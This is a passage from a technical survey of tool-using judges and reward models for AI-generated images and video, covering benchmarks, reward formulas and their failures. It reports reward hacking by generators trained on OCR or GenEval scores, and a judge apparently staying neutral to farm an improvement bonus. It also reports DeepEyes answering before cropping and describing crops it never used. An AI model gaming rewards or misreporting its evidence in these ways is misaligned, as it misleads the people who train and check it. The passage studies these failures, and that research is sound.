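| ARMBench-VL | 46.1 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| V* Bench | 75.4 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| HR-Bench, 4K images | 69.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HR-Bench, 8K images | 64.6 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

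Giving tools to an untrained model made it worse, by 25 points on V* Bench. After training, the tools helped on every benchmark, but by only 3.2 to 5.4 points. ARM-Thinker without tools was well ahead of the base model, though the paper calls the two comparable. On ARMBench-VL, it kept about 13 of the 18.5 points it had gained when the tools were off. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to judge and to read images better. Tool use during training may have helped with that learning, but this test can't show whether it did.

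### What carries over to generated images

These results show that a VLM of modest size can learn to call tools and that the calls improve its verdicts. They don't show that ARM-Thinker would notice a malformed hand, because it was trained and tested on written answers. When two answers give different zip codes, it is clear exactly what the judge should look up, but there is no similar cue to check the fingers in two portraits made from the same prompt.

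Cropping is the only tool that would transfer directly to a generated portrait. If the tool doubled the width and height of a crop of our 84-pixel hand, the hand would take up 36 visual tokens instead of 9. The text checks could examine the wording on a sign, but only after OCR had extracted it.

The training method could transfer more easily than the judge. GPT-4o-mini's flawed answers serve the same purpose as the planted errors in FOCUS or the damaged hands in HandEval, so a developer could train a tool-using judge on pairs of intact and damaged images. *Getting Space Right* (2026) is an early attempt to use perceptual tools in a reward for image generation.

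### VR-Thinker and the frames between the samples

A video judge has a stronger reason to call tools, because it usually hasn't received the whole video. Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so most judges are given only a few. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that can request more. It compares two videos made from the same prompt, starting with four evenly spaced frames from each. About 16% of the videos in one of its test sets have around 173 frames, and in those videos four samples leave gaps of roughly 40 frames. The judge could easily miss a hand that has six fingers for only ten frames. Requesting frames from a gap would give it new information, unlike enlarging part of a frame it already has.

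VR-Thinker briefly summarizes the first frames, writes out its reasoning and gives a provisional verdict with a confidence level. If its confidence is low, it requests frames by number, and software returns them. The final verdict covers agreement with the prompt, visual quality, motion quality and overall preference.

To save memory, the system removes retrieved frames after a set number of rounds and keeps only the written summaries. The number of visual tokens is therefore roughly

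$$(N_{in} + p\,N_{ex})\,V$$

where $N_{in}$ is the number of initial frames, $N_{ex}$ is the number of frames per call, $p$ is the number of rounds for which frames stay in memory and $V$ is the number of tokens per frame. With eight initial frames, eight frames per call and $p = 1$, the total stays at about 8,000 tokens however many calls the judge makes. If it kept every frame, five calls would bring the total to 24,000. However, a defect that the judge leaves out of its summary disappears from memory along with the frame.

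#### Three training stages and an incentive to explore

VR-Thinker also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It is first trained on 1,200 GPT-4o trajectories whose verdicts all match the human labels. It then generates its own trajectories for a large set of video pairs and is trained on those with the correct format and entirely correct verdicts. The third stage is GRPO. Replacing GPT-4o with either of two smaller open models in the first stage made almost no difference by the end of training, so GPT-4o mainly contributed the format.

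The GRPO reward gives equal weight to the overall verdict and the average over the three separate qualities, which makes it harder to score well by guessing. Two further terms encourage tool use.

The first rewards each improvement in accuracy from one provisional verdict to the next. When these improvements are added up, the intermediate steps cancel, which leaves

$$r_{gain} = k\,(r_{last} - r_{first})$$

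where $r_{first}$ and $r_{last}$ are the accuracy scores of the first and last verdicts, and $k$ is 0.2. Including the ordinary accuracy reward, a judge that is fully correct from the start earns 1.0. One that starts out completely wrong and then corrects itself earns 1.2. Higher values of $k$ did not improve results, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge stayed deliberately neutral at first in order to collect a larger gain later.

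The second term keeps the judge from giving up on tools:

$$r_{explore} = 0.5 \times \max(0.2 - s,\, 0)$$

Here $s$ is the share of a pair's trajectories that use the tool, and only those trajectories receive the bonus. With eight trajectories per pair, the bonus applies only when exactly one uses the tool, and it is then 0.0375. If two use it, the share is already 25%, above the 20% threshold. The threshold keeps training from rewarding tool calls indefinitely. But if the judge stops calling the tool altogether, no trajectory can receive the bonus, so the bonus can't bring tool use back.

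#### Results against a judge that only reasons in text

UnifiedReward-Think, a judge of the same size, reasons in text about a fixed set of frames. The table gives the percentage of video pairs judged correctly, leaving out ties.

| Test set | UnifiedReward-Think, 8 frames | UnifiedReward-Think, 32 frames | UnifiedReward-Think, 256 frames | VR-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
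| VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.1 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 71.9 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 75.6 |

VR-Thinker led the eight-frame version by 1.4 to 3.7 points. For the longest tenth of the videos, its lead grew to 2.9 to 5.2 points, which is consistent with the extra frames helping. Supplying more frames from the start helped the other judge much less. The two models also had different training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tool.

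Wang and colleagues also replaced the requested frames with random ones from the same videos, and accuracy clearly fell. The judge was therefore choosing useful frames, although adding random frames may give lower accuracy than adding no extra frames. Removing either of the two incentives also lowered accuracy, and removing the reward for improvement lowered it more.

On one graphics processor, VR-Thinker took 7.55 seconds per judgment, compared with 5.40 seconds for UnifiedReward-Think with eight frames and 10.31 seconds with 32. These times add up when a judge scores every sample during a generator's training.

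VR-Thinker spends some of its time on unnecessary tool calls. In one example, the prompt asks for a girl walking forward. The first video shows her and the second shows an empty street. The verdict is already clear, but VR-Thinker requests more frames in case the girl appears in the second video between the sampled frames. It also requests more frames when two videos are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues call this reasoning "overly cautious" and report that it rarely affects the verdict.

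### Why the price of a call is hard to set

A penalty in the reward can discourage unnecessary tool calls, but *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this goes wrong. Its model, again based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about images rather than judging them. The model first receives a shrunken image with a quarter of the visual tokens, and it can either answer directly or request the original. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for the correct format, minus any penalty.

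Without a penalty, the model learned to request the original image every time, because higher resolution generally improves accuracy. When Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for correct answers that had used the original, the model learned to always answer directly. They attribute this to lucky guesses from blurry images, which received a higher reward than correct answers based on the original.

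GRPO probably contributed as well. If all answers to an easy question are correct and half of them used the original, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and even a tiny penalty leads to advantages of +1 and −1.

The solution was to make the penalty depend on how useful the shrunken image is for each question. Yang and colleagues compute

$$r = \frac{C_{direct}}{C_{direct} + C_{high}}$$

where $C_{direct}$ and $C_{high}$ are the numbers of correct answers without and with the original. If $r$ is below 0.2, direct answers lose 0.1. Otherwise, answers that used the original lose 0.1.

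Suppose the model answers a question about small print sixteen times, eight times directly and eight times with the original. It gets one direct answer right and seven of the others, so $r$ is 0.125. The rewards are:

| Answer | Flat penalty | VisionThink's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, correct | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Direct, wrong | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| With the original, correct | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| With the original, wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |

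A lucky guess no longer earns the highest reward. Training also used 10,000 questions that needed the original image and 10,000 that did not. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the trained model used about 51% of the base model's visual tokens and performed slightly better. On two of the benchmarks, it answered at least 70% of questions without requesting the original. On charts, where it often requested the original, it was slower than a similarly trained model that received the full image from the start, because it had to process two images.

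A weakness of the rule is that it compares numbers of correct answers rather than success rates. If all sixteen attempts are correct but only two are direct, $r$ is again 0.125, so the rule penalizes direct answers even though both were correct.

A pairwise image judge would also need a different threshold, because guessing between two images is right half the time, which makes lucky guesses far more common than with open questions. Suppose a judge is right 50% of the time without a crop and 90% with one, and tries both equally often. Then $r$ is about 0.36, and a threshold of 0.2 would penalize the crop even though it helps a lot. Even if cropping made the judge perfect, $r$ would only fall to a third. The threshold would have to be between a third and a half.

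Other methods try to measure whether a particular call was useful. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) describes one, AdaTooler-V, which scales the reward to encourage calls only when they bring a measurable benefit. *PSGAgent* (2026), a paper on describing how objects in a scene relate to each other, rewards a zoom only if the crop is small and contains at least one correctly identified relation. This rule prevents the model from earning a reward by cropping almost the entire image, but it requires labels. *CanvasAgent* (2026), which presents an agent that creates and edits images, penalizes failed, repeated, excessive and missing calls separately.

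*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) needs no extra labels. It compares how the chosen crop and deliberately wrong crops affect the model's next-step predictions, and rewards the chosen crop if its effect differs clearly from theirs. If a judge of portraits were trained this way, a crop of a six-fingered hand would earn more reward than a crop of the wall behind it, provided that enlarging the extra finger changes the judge's predictions.

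## Object detectors and text readers as part of the judge: GenEval, OCR rewards and evaluation agents

When ARM-Thinker crops an image, it still has to interpret the pixels. An object detector or OCR program returns an interpretation, such as a list of named boxes or a string of letters, which a few fixed rules can turn into a score without a VLM. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a benchmark for image generators based on this principle. It became one of the most popular benchmarks in the field, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still uses it with the official GenEval detector.

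### How GenEval checks a prompt

GenEval has 553 short prompts made from six templates, each with its own checks:

| Task | Example | What the image must pass |
|---|---|---|
| One object | a photo of a bicycle | The detector finds a bicycle |
| Two objects | a photo of a book and a laptop | It finds at least one of each |
| Counting | a photo of three dogs | It finds exactly three dogs |
| Colour | a photo of a red bicycle | It finds a bicycle, and a classifier calls it red |
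| Position | a photo of a suitcase below a dining table | It finds both, and the suitcase's box is lower |
| Two colours | a photo of a red bicycle and a white dog | It finds both, each in the right colour |

An image passes only if it passes every check for its prompt. The generator makes four images per prompt, and its overall score is the average pass rate over the six tasks.

The detector is Mask2Former, trained on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each object it finds, it returns a name, a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval ignores objects with a confidence below 0.3, except in the counting task, where the threshold is 0.9.

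The prompt about three dogs shows why counting needs a stricter threshold. Suppose the image shows three dogs, two of them overlapping. The detector returns a box for each dog, with confidences of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, plus a box around the overlapping pair at 0.55 and another around one dog's head and shoulders at 0.38. With a threshold of 0.3, GenEval would count five dogs and fail a correct image, while a threshold of 0.9 gives the right count. Ghosh and colleagues found that surplus boxes were common when an image had several objects of one type. The stricter threshold raised agreement with people on counting from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

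Some miscounts remain. If the detector merges the overlapping dogs into one box, no threshold recovers the missing dog. If it is only 0.85 confident about a partly hidden dog, the stricter threshold wrongly removes it.

To check an object's colour, GenEval crops the image to the object's bounding box and uses the object's outline to paint the background grey. CLIP then compares the result with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for ten colours, and GenEval picks the closest match. Cropping and masking matter most when a prompt names two coloured objects, where they raised kappa from 0.01 to 0.49, because otherwise both objects are in the image CLIP receives. The method has trouble with objects that have holes, because the outline may include whatever is visible through them.

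For positions, GenEval compares the centres of the two boxes. With heights measured downwards from the top of the image, object B is below object A if

$$y_B - y_A > 0.1\,(h_A + h_B)$$

where $y$ is the height of a box's centre and $h$ is the height of the box. The margin on the right keeps GenEval from declaring a position when two objects nearly coincide. But it also causes errors. Suppose a suitcase stands on the floor under a table 300 pixels high, with its base level with the table's feet. The inequality then holds only if the suitcase is less than 200 pixels high. GenEval would reject a taller one, although anyone can see that it is under the table.

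### Why GenEval's scores fell behind human judgments

In 2023 Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval's judgments matched the annotators' 83% of the time, not far below the 88% agreement between annotators. On images where all annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators, using the majority vote of three annotators for each image. The table gives the percentage of images accepted. The last column gives the expected score if the detector still made errors at the 2023 rate, as explained below.

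| Generator | GenEval | People | Expected at the 2023 error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78.4 |

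GenEval's scores were about right for the oldest generators but 9 to 18 points too low for the last four in the table. It also got their order wrong, placing Gemini third when people rated it highest. Papers often claim progress on GenEval from gains of 2 or 3 points, which are much smaller than these errors.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to the changing style of generated images. But the gap would have grown even if the detector had stayed exactly as accurate as in 2023. Suppose it misjudges 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones. If people accept a share $h$ of a generator's images, GenEval reports

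$$s = 0.83\,h + 0.17\,(1-h)$$

For a weak generator, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancel out. A strong generator makes few incorrect images to wrongly accept, so wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances. This formula gives the last column of the table, which is within four points of GenEval's actual score for every generator.

The equal split between the two kinds of error is an assumption, and the error rate isn't really constant. When Qwen-Image received longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, GenEval accepted 87.2% of its images, above the 79.6% the formula predicts. Still, much of the gap can be explained without any decline in the detector's accuracy. A gap also appeared in the original study, where human raters gave IF-XL, the best generator tested, 72% and GenEval gave it 61%.

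Most of GenEval's rejections of a strong generator's images are therefore wrong. It rejected 24.6% of Gemini's images, while people rejected only 6.9%, so at least 72% of its rejections must have been mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators, reports a similar result. GPT-5.5 checked 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected and found that 190 (83.7%) met the prompt. This audit is weaker evidence than the human study, because GPT-5.5 may have overlooked real errors.

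#### Replacing the detector with questions

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, counts and relations. People accepted at most 35.8% of any generator's images. For automatic scoring, Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with Soft-TIFA, which prompts Qwen3-VL-8B with one question about each element and records the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The image's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

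Suppose an image gets three elements right and one wrong, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.74, but the geometric mean is 0.54 because it gives the single failure more weight. Soft-TIFA scored a correct image above an incorrect one in 94.5% of cases, while asking a single question about the whole prompt did so in 92.4%.

Soft-TIFA tends to overrate images, whereas GenEval underrates them. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 44.6%, although people accepted only 31.0% of the images. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which still gives the example image 0.54 where people would give it zero. Because Soft-TIFA relies on a VLM for every answer, it can also miss what the VLM misses, a problem that using a detector was supposed to avoid.

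### Rewarding correct spelling

An OCR reward compares the letters in an image with the letters that the prompt requested. It usually relies on edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. With a distance of $d$ and a requested string of $n$ letters, a common formula is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{d}{n},\, 0\right)$$

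If the prompt specifies a sign reading "COFFEE" and the OCR program outputs "COEFEE", replacing the third letter with an F corrects the error, so the edit distance is 1 and the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. One wrong letter in a 30-letter slogan lowers the reward by only 0.03, but GRPO would penalize both errors equally if the text in the other images in the group were spelled correctly.

The reward depends only on the string the OCR program reads, so it doesn't measure how well the letters are drawn. Suppose the third letter on the sign is an F with a stray stroke at its foot. The sign earns 1.0 if the program reads that letter as an F and 0.83 if it reads an E. Developers want OCR programs to cope with unusual fonts, blur and damaged print, so a better program may well accept more malformed letters. A generator's OCR accuracy can't show how often the program accepts malformed letters,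 because it counts them as correct.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that Flow-GRPO training with an OCR reward raised the OCR accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.91. But expert evaluators who compared images on 100 prompts rated the trained generator below the original on aesthetics and image quality. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

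A common precaution is to penalize the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. In this experiment the penalty limited OCR accuracy to 0.80. Mao and colleagues instead combined the OCR score with a second reward:

$$R = \lambda\, r_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\, \text{sim}(x, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the CLIP similarity between the generated image $x$ and a reference image $x_{\text{ref}}$ for the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. OCR accuracy stayed at 0.91, and evaluators preferred the new images to those from OCR training alone in 85.3% of aesthetic comparisons. Aesthetics were still slightly worse than the original generator's. The references came from Qwen-Image, a newer generator, so some of the improvement may come from imitating it.

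### Agents that route checks to tools

GenEval's prompts follow fixed templates, so its developers could decide in advance which check each prompt needs. An evaluation agent handles more varied requests by breaking a task into parts and sending each part to a suitable tool.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, use this approach to judge edited images. A VLM first lists the objects in a photograph, and the agent then writes a series of three edits, such as changing a pole's colour and then adding a bench. After each edit, the type of instruction determines the tool:

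| What to check | Tool | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An object added, removed or replaced | Grounding DINO, a detector | Whether the objects are present or absent as requested |
| An object moved | Grounding DINO | Which box centre is further left, for example |
| A changed count | Grounding DINO | Whether the detections match the requested number |
| A changed colour, material, text or background | Qwen2-VL, a VLM | A question about crops from before and after the edit |
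| Everything else unchanged | DINOv3, an image encoder | Similarity of the untouched objects and background |
| Visual quality | HPSv3 | Predicted human preference |

A fixed table determines which tool to call, so no model makes that choice during the evaluation. The checks of whether an edit followed its instruction agreed with human ratings 81.3% of the time, more often than VLMs alone or a CLIP-based score. The comparison with VLMs alone is the closest to a test of removing the detector.

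The agreement rate may be lower for edits outside this benchmark. Chen and colleagues used Grounding DINO to confirm the objects in each photograph and discarded uncertain detections before writing any edits. This keeps some detector errors out of the scores, but it also skews the benchmark towards objects the detector finds easily. Errors accumulate over a series, because a series succeeds only if all three edits pass. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of good edits, independently of the others, 27% of flawless series would fail.

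CIGEval, a framework for judging images generated from conditions, divides the evaluation into small checks and selects specialized visual tools for them, according to *Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

#### Testing a generator with a few images

Tian and colleagues' own agent assesses a whole generator. A user asks, for example, how well the generator assigns colours to objects. A language model chooses one aspect to test, and another writes or selects a few prompts. The generator makes the images, a tool scores them, and the first model decides whether to continue or write a conclusion. The tools come from two established benchmarks, T2I-CompBench for images and VBench for videos. A VLM answers questions that these tools don't cover.

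The agent's main advantage is speed. It needed about 26 images and five to eight minutes to evaluate one aspect of an image generator, while T2I-CompBench needed 3,000 images and two to six and a half hours.

To measure accuracy, Tian and colleagues divided the benchmark's scores into five levels, from very low to very high, and checked whether the agent chose the same level. With GPT-4o as the planner, the agent picked the exact level in 53.8% of trials on T2I-CompBench and came within one level in 96.3%. Random guessing would be exactly right 20% of the time and within one level 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the true level. The agent used the benchmark's own tools, so if those tools misjudge images, the agent can repeat their errors and still be counted as correct.

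Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed the overall results. Tian and colleagues also trained a small open model to do the planning for video generators. It came within one level in 97.1% of trials on overall consistency, but in only 35.7% on object class, 42.9% on human actions and 47.1% on spatial relations, which is no better than guessing.

The small number of samples probably explains part of this. If a generator draws the requested object for 70% of prompts, the measured rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with nine prompts and about 8 with 30. When Tian and colleagues gave the original agent 30 prompts on four weak aspects of two video generators, the share of answers within one level rose by 15 points on average.

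Adding tools and planning doesn't reliably improve a judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that gather evidence before scoring and found uneven gains on three benchmarks, particularly when predicting preferences.

### What a box or a string leaves out

Detectors and OCR suit requirements that the prompt states exactly, such as three dogs or the word "COFFEE", but are much less useful for defects that the prompt doesn't mention. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GenEval can count people but not the fingers on their hands, because the detector's list of objects is too coarse. A detector that accepts any word, such as Grounding DINO, can search for hands, but a box labelled "hand" doesn't show whether the hand is well formed. The detector's confidence is a poor measure of this, because a normal hand that is blurred or partly hidden can also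 score low.

EdiVal-Agent has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues use HPSv3 to score visual quality and report that score separately. The score tended to rise when GPT-Image-1 beautified a photograph it was only supposed to edit, so a high score doesn't mean the hands are correct.

A tool's errors affect the score differently depending on how the judge uses its output. In GenEval, a wrong count fails the image outright. In EdiVal-Agent, a box around the wrong object can lead the VLM to give a correct answer about the wrong crop. A generator trained on such a score can also learn to exploit the tool's consistent errors. With GenEval, it could raise its reward by drawing dogs far apart and suitcases short enough for the position rule, even though its earlier images already met the prompt.

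A VLM given both the image and the tool's output as evidence could overrule a wrong box. It could also ignore a correct one, as some judges do in MissingBench-Verified, a test of missing parts.

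## Judges that inspect an image and still report a missing part: MissingBench-Verified

A detector can correct a judge only if the judge accepts the detector's output. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs accept that output, using pictures of familiar objects that lack an expected part, such as an aircraft without engines. Image generators also leave out parts, for example when they draw a bicycle without pedals or a hand with four fingers.

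### Photographs with one part removed

Guo and colleagues chose photographs by hand and removed one part from each, using Nano Banana 2, an image editing model, for most and an online eraser for the rest. People checked the results and discarded edits that had failed or looked unnatural, which left 118 images.

The question asks whether a named part is visible. The model writes out its reasoning and then picks one of three answers: clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Either of the first two is correct for an original photograph, and only "not visible" is correct for an edited one. The table gives percentages of images.

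| Model | Originals, part reported | Edited, "not visible" (correct) | Edited, "hard to see" | Edited, "clearly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 47.5 | 0.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 48.3 | 22.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 49.2 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 52.5 | 0.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 57.6 | 16.9 | 25.4 |
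| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 58.5 | 9.3 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 75.4 | 1.7 | 22.9 |

All ten models recognized the part in at least 93% of the originals, but they noticed it was missing in only 44 to 75% of the edited images. A judge would probably do worse, because it isn't asked about specific parts, such as an aircraft's engines, when it rates an image.

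The results give GPT-5.2 a recall of 57.6% and a false alarm rate of 6.8%. If 50 of 1,000 generated aircraft had no engines, GPT-5.2 would catch 29 of the 50 at these rates and wrongly flag 65 of the other 950, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

GPT-4o recognized the missing part in 69 of the 118 images, and GPT-5.2, released about a year and a half later, did so in 68. They also did equally well on the originals, so the newer model shows no progress in recognizing missing parts. Most other differences between the models are less certain, because a score near 58% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Guo and colleagues present the test as a diagnosis of one failure and don't claim to rank the models.

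### Crops, longer reasoning and a simulated detector

Three of the models were also tested with tools for cropping, changing brightness and contrast, and converting the image to pure black and white. The share of edited images they judged correctly rose from 70.3% to 75.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 47.5% to 51.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but stayed at 48.3% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In one case, a model's crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at an aircraft's tail, was missing, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off.

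More reasoning did not help either, much as in FOCUS. GPT-5.2 judged 65.3% of the edited images correctly with no reasoning, 66.1% at the low setting and 57.6% at the two highest settings. The decline is not statistically significant. Its share of "hard to see" answers rose from 8.5% without reasoning to 22.0% at the highest setting.

Guo and colleagues tested how the models respond to correct outside evidence by inserting an invented detector result into the conversation. The result was always that the detector had not found the part. The models' average accuracy on the edited images rose from 56% to 66% when they received this result before answering. When they received it after a first answer and had to answer again, the average was 64%.

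The effect varied between models. Qwen 3.5 Plus improved most, from 48.3% to 73.7%, when it received the detector's result after its first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82.2% in the same setting and was the only model above 80%. When the result came first, it scored 72.0%, slightly below its 75.4% without a detector. GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% in both settings. Some models therefore still reported a part as present after the detector had correctly found it missing.

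It is less clear that they were wrong to doubt the tool. Guo and colleagues call the simulated detector perfect, but its result came with a low confidence value, which a model could read as uncertainty. Real detectors also often fail to find small parts. The same paper tested two, OWLv2 and YOLOE, which search for any named object:

| Detector and threshold | Originals, part found | Edited images, part correctly not found |
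|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, default | 47.4% | 83.8% |
| OWLv2, lowered | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| YOLOE, default | 8.0% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE, lowered | 69.5% | 54.2% |

At its default threshold, OWLv2 finds nothing in 83.8% of the edited images, but also finds nothing in 52.6% of the originals. If the part is equally likely to be present or missing, a result of "not found" raises the probability that it is missing from 50% to only

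$$\frac{0.838}{0.838 + 0.526} \approx 61\%$$

For YOLOE, the figure is 51%, so its failure to detect a part is almost no evidence that the part is missing. A judge would be right to give such a result little weight. Guo and colleagues also tested the simulated detector only on edited images, where a model that blindly repeated the detector's output would get a perfect score. Giving the models the same output for the original images would have shown whether those that improved were weighing the evidence or just accepting it.

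The two detectors, YOLOE and OWLv2, fail in different ways. YOLOE doesn't recognize some parts at all. For example, it missed a Windows start button even at a confidence threshold of 0.01. OWLv2 finds more parts at a lower threshold, but then confuses similar ones. In one edited image, it mistook a bubbler hole for the removed drain holes. Even at its best threshold, OWLv2 was right for only 65.7% of all images. Every VLM was right for at least 71% when original and edited images count equally.

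Fine-tuning on easier pictures of objects with missing parts did not transfer to the benchmark's edited images. NegAwareQwen-27B, a model trained this way, recognized that a part was missing in about 42% of them, fewer than any of the ten general models did.

### Expectation, or a part that is hard to judge?

Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to models relying more on what they expect to see than on the image, as with the extra-legged animals described earlier. The individual answers they read fit this explanation. Models dismissed tool results, described a missing part as out of frame or hidden behind another object, and gave details of parts that were not there.

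For comparison, Guo and colleagues ran three of the models on RH-Bench, an existing test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image. The models scored 75.6 to 89.8%, better than on the edited photographs. Guo and colleagues argue that a bathroom without a toothbrush is plausible, so models more readily report that the toothbrush is absent than that an aircraft has no engines. But the two tests also use different images and questions, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to plausibility alone.

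Perhaps the absence is hard to see. The high scores on the originals don't rule this out, because a model that always answered "clearly visible" would get every original right. People checked the quality of the edits, but the paper doesn't report how often people answer the question correctly. However, if the relevant area had been too small, cropping should have helped more, and a model failed to acknowledge the missing stabilizer even in a clear crop.

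The answer options may also cause errors, since none of them lets a model say it can't tell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score but also gave the fewest "clearly visible" answers, 16.1%. It answered "hard to see" for 39.8% of the edited images, and some of these answers may be hedges. Hedging can't explain why Qwen 3.5 Flash answered "clearly visible" for 51.7% of the images, although a few of those answers could refer to a similar part that remained in the picture.

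Expectation is therefore the most likely cause of many errors, but the test does not show how many. A stronger experiment would also use the same editing tool to remove things of the same size that nobody expects, such as a sticker on the aircraft's body. If models noticed those absences more often, expectation would have to be the reason. The test would also need generated images, since all 118 of its images are edited photographs.

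### Crops that do not affect the answer

In the stabilizer example, the model chose a useful crop and then explained away what it showed. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which a model answers correctly although its crops show nothing useful. They examined DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two 7-billion-parameter VLMs that learned to crop through reinforcement learning. Both answer questions about photographs, as in V* Bench, rather than judging images.

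For each correct answer on V* Bench, GPT-4o checked whether any of the model's crops showed an object named in the question. At least one did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the other cases, the crops could not have supplied the answer, but a reader who saw them next to the answer would wrongly take them for the evidence.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether models read the crops they receive. When a model requested its first crop on V* Bench, they returned a different image and used a second model to check what the first wrote next. The table gives percentages of cases. The two groups trained the models CodeV and FaithTwI to use crops properly.

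| Model | Reports the object in a random crop without it | Reports the object in a black image | Denies the object in a crop that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 98.0 | 1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9 | 95.1 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

DeepEyes reported the object almost every time, whatever the crop showed. The original photograph was still in its context, so it may have been describing the object in that photograph. Its final answer would then be correct, but its statement about the crop would be false. Four annotators' labels agreed with the automatic ones for 95.6% of the replaced images.

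One reason is that DeepEyes often answers first and crops afterwards. For 88.0% of the questions, its text stated or clearly implied an answer before the first crop, and 95.2% of those answers stayed the same to the end. For example, it answered a question about the colour of a cart by writing that the cart was green, choosing that option and then zooming in. Pixel-Reasoner stated or implied an answer that early for only 21.8% of the questions and CodeV for 8.2%, so their errors must have other causes.

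The crops also did little for accuracy. On V* Bench, DeepEyes scored 81.8% with its tool and 83.8% without it. Across V* Bench and the two HR-Bench sets, the tool raised the accuracy of DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV by at most about three points. An image judge trained the same way could settle on a portrait's score before cropping a hand, then describe five fingers without using the crop.

### Rewarding crops that show the object

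Hou and colleagues blame the reward. If training rewards only correct answers, or adds a bonus for any tool call, the model has no reason to choose its crops well. They trained CodeV, which writes short programs to crop or rotate the image, with the reward

$$R = \lambda_{acc}\, r_{acc} + \lambda_{tool}\, r_{tool}$$

where $r_{acc}$ measures whether the answer is correct and $r_{tool}$ is the average score of the tool outputs. The weight $\lambda_{tool}$ is smaller than $\lambda_{acc}$, so the answer still matters most. A second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each output. It receives the question and the crop but not CodeV's reasoning, so CodeV can't raise its score by describing a bad crop persuasively. According to the supplement to *CodeV*, a crop that clearly shows a relevant object earns 1, a partial match earns 0.5 and a crop that doesn't match still earns 0.25.

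CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of V* Bench questions correctly, but CodeV more often did so with a crop that showed the object. It managed both on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. On HR-Bench 8K, which has much larger images, CodeV managed both on only 13.3% of questions, although it answered 71.3% correctly.

But this reward checks only what the crop shows, not what the model then writes about it. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, CodeV reported the object missing in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. It often zoomed in again afterwards. This looks like careful checking, but it happened whether or not the crop was useful.

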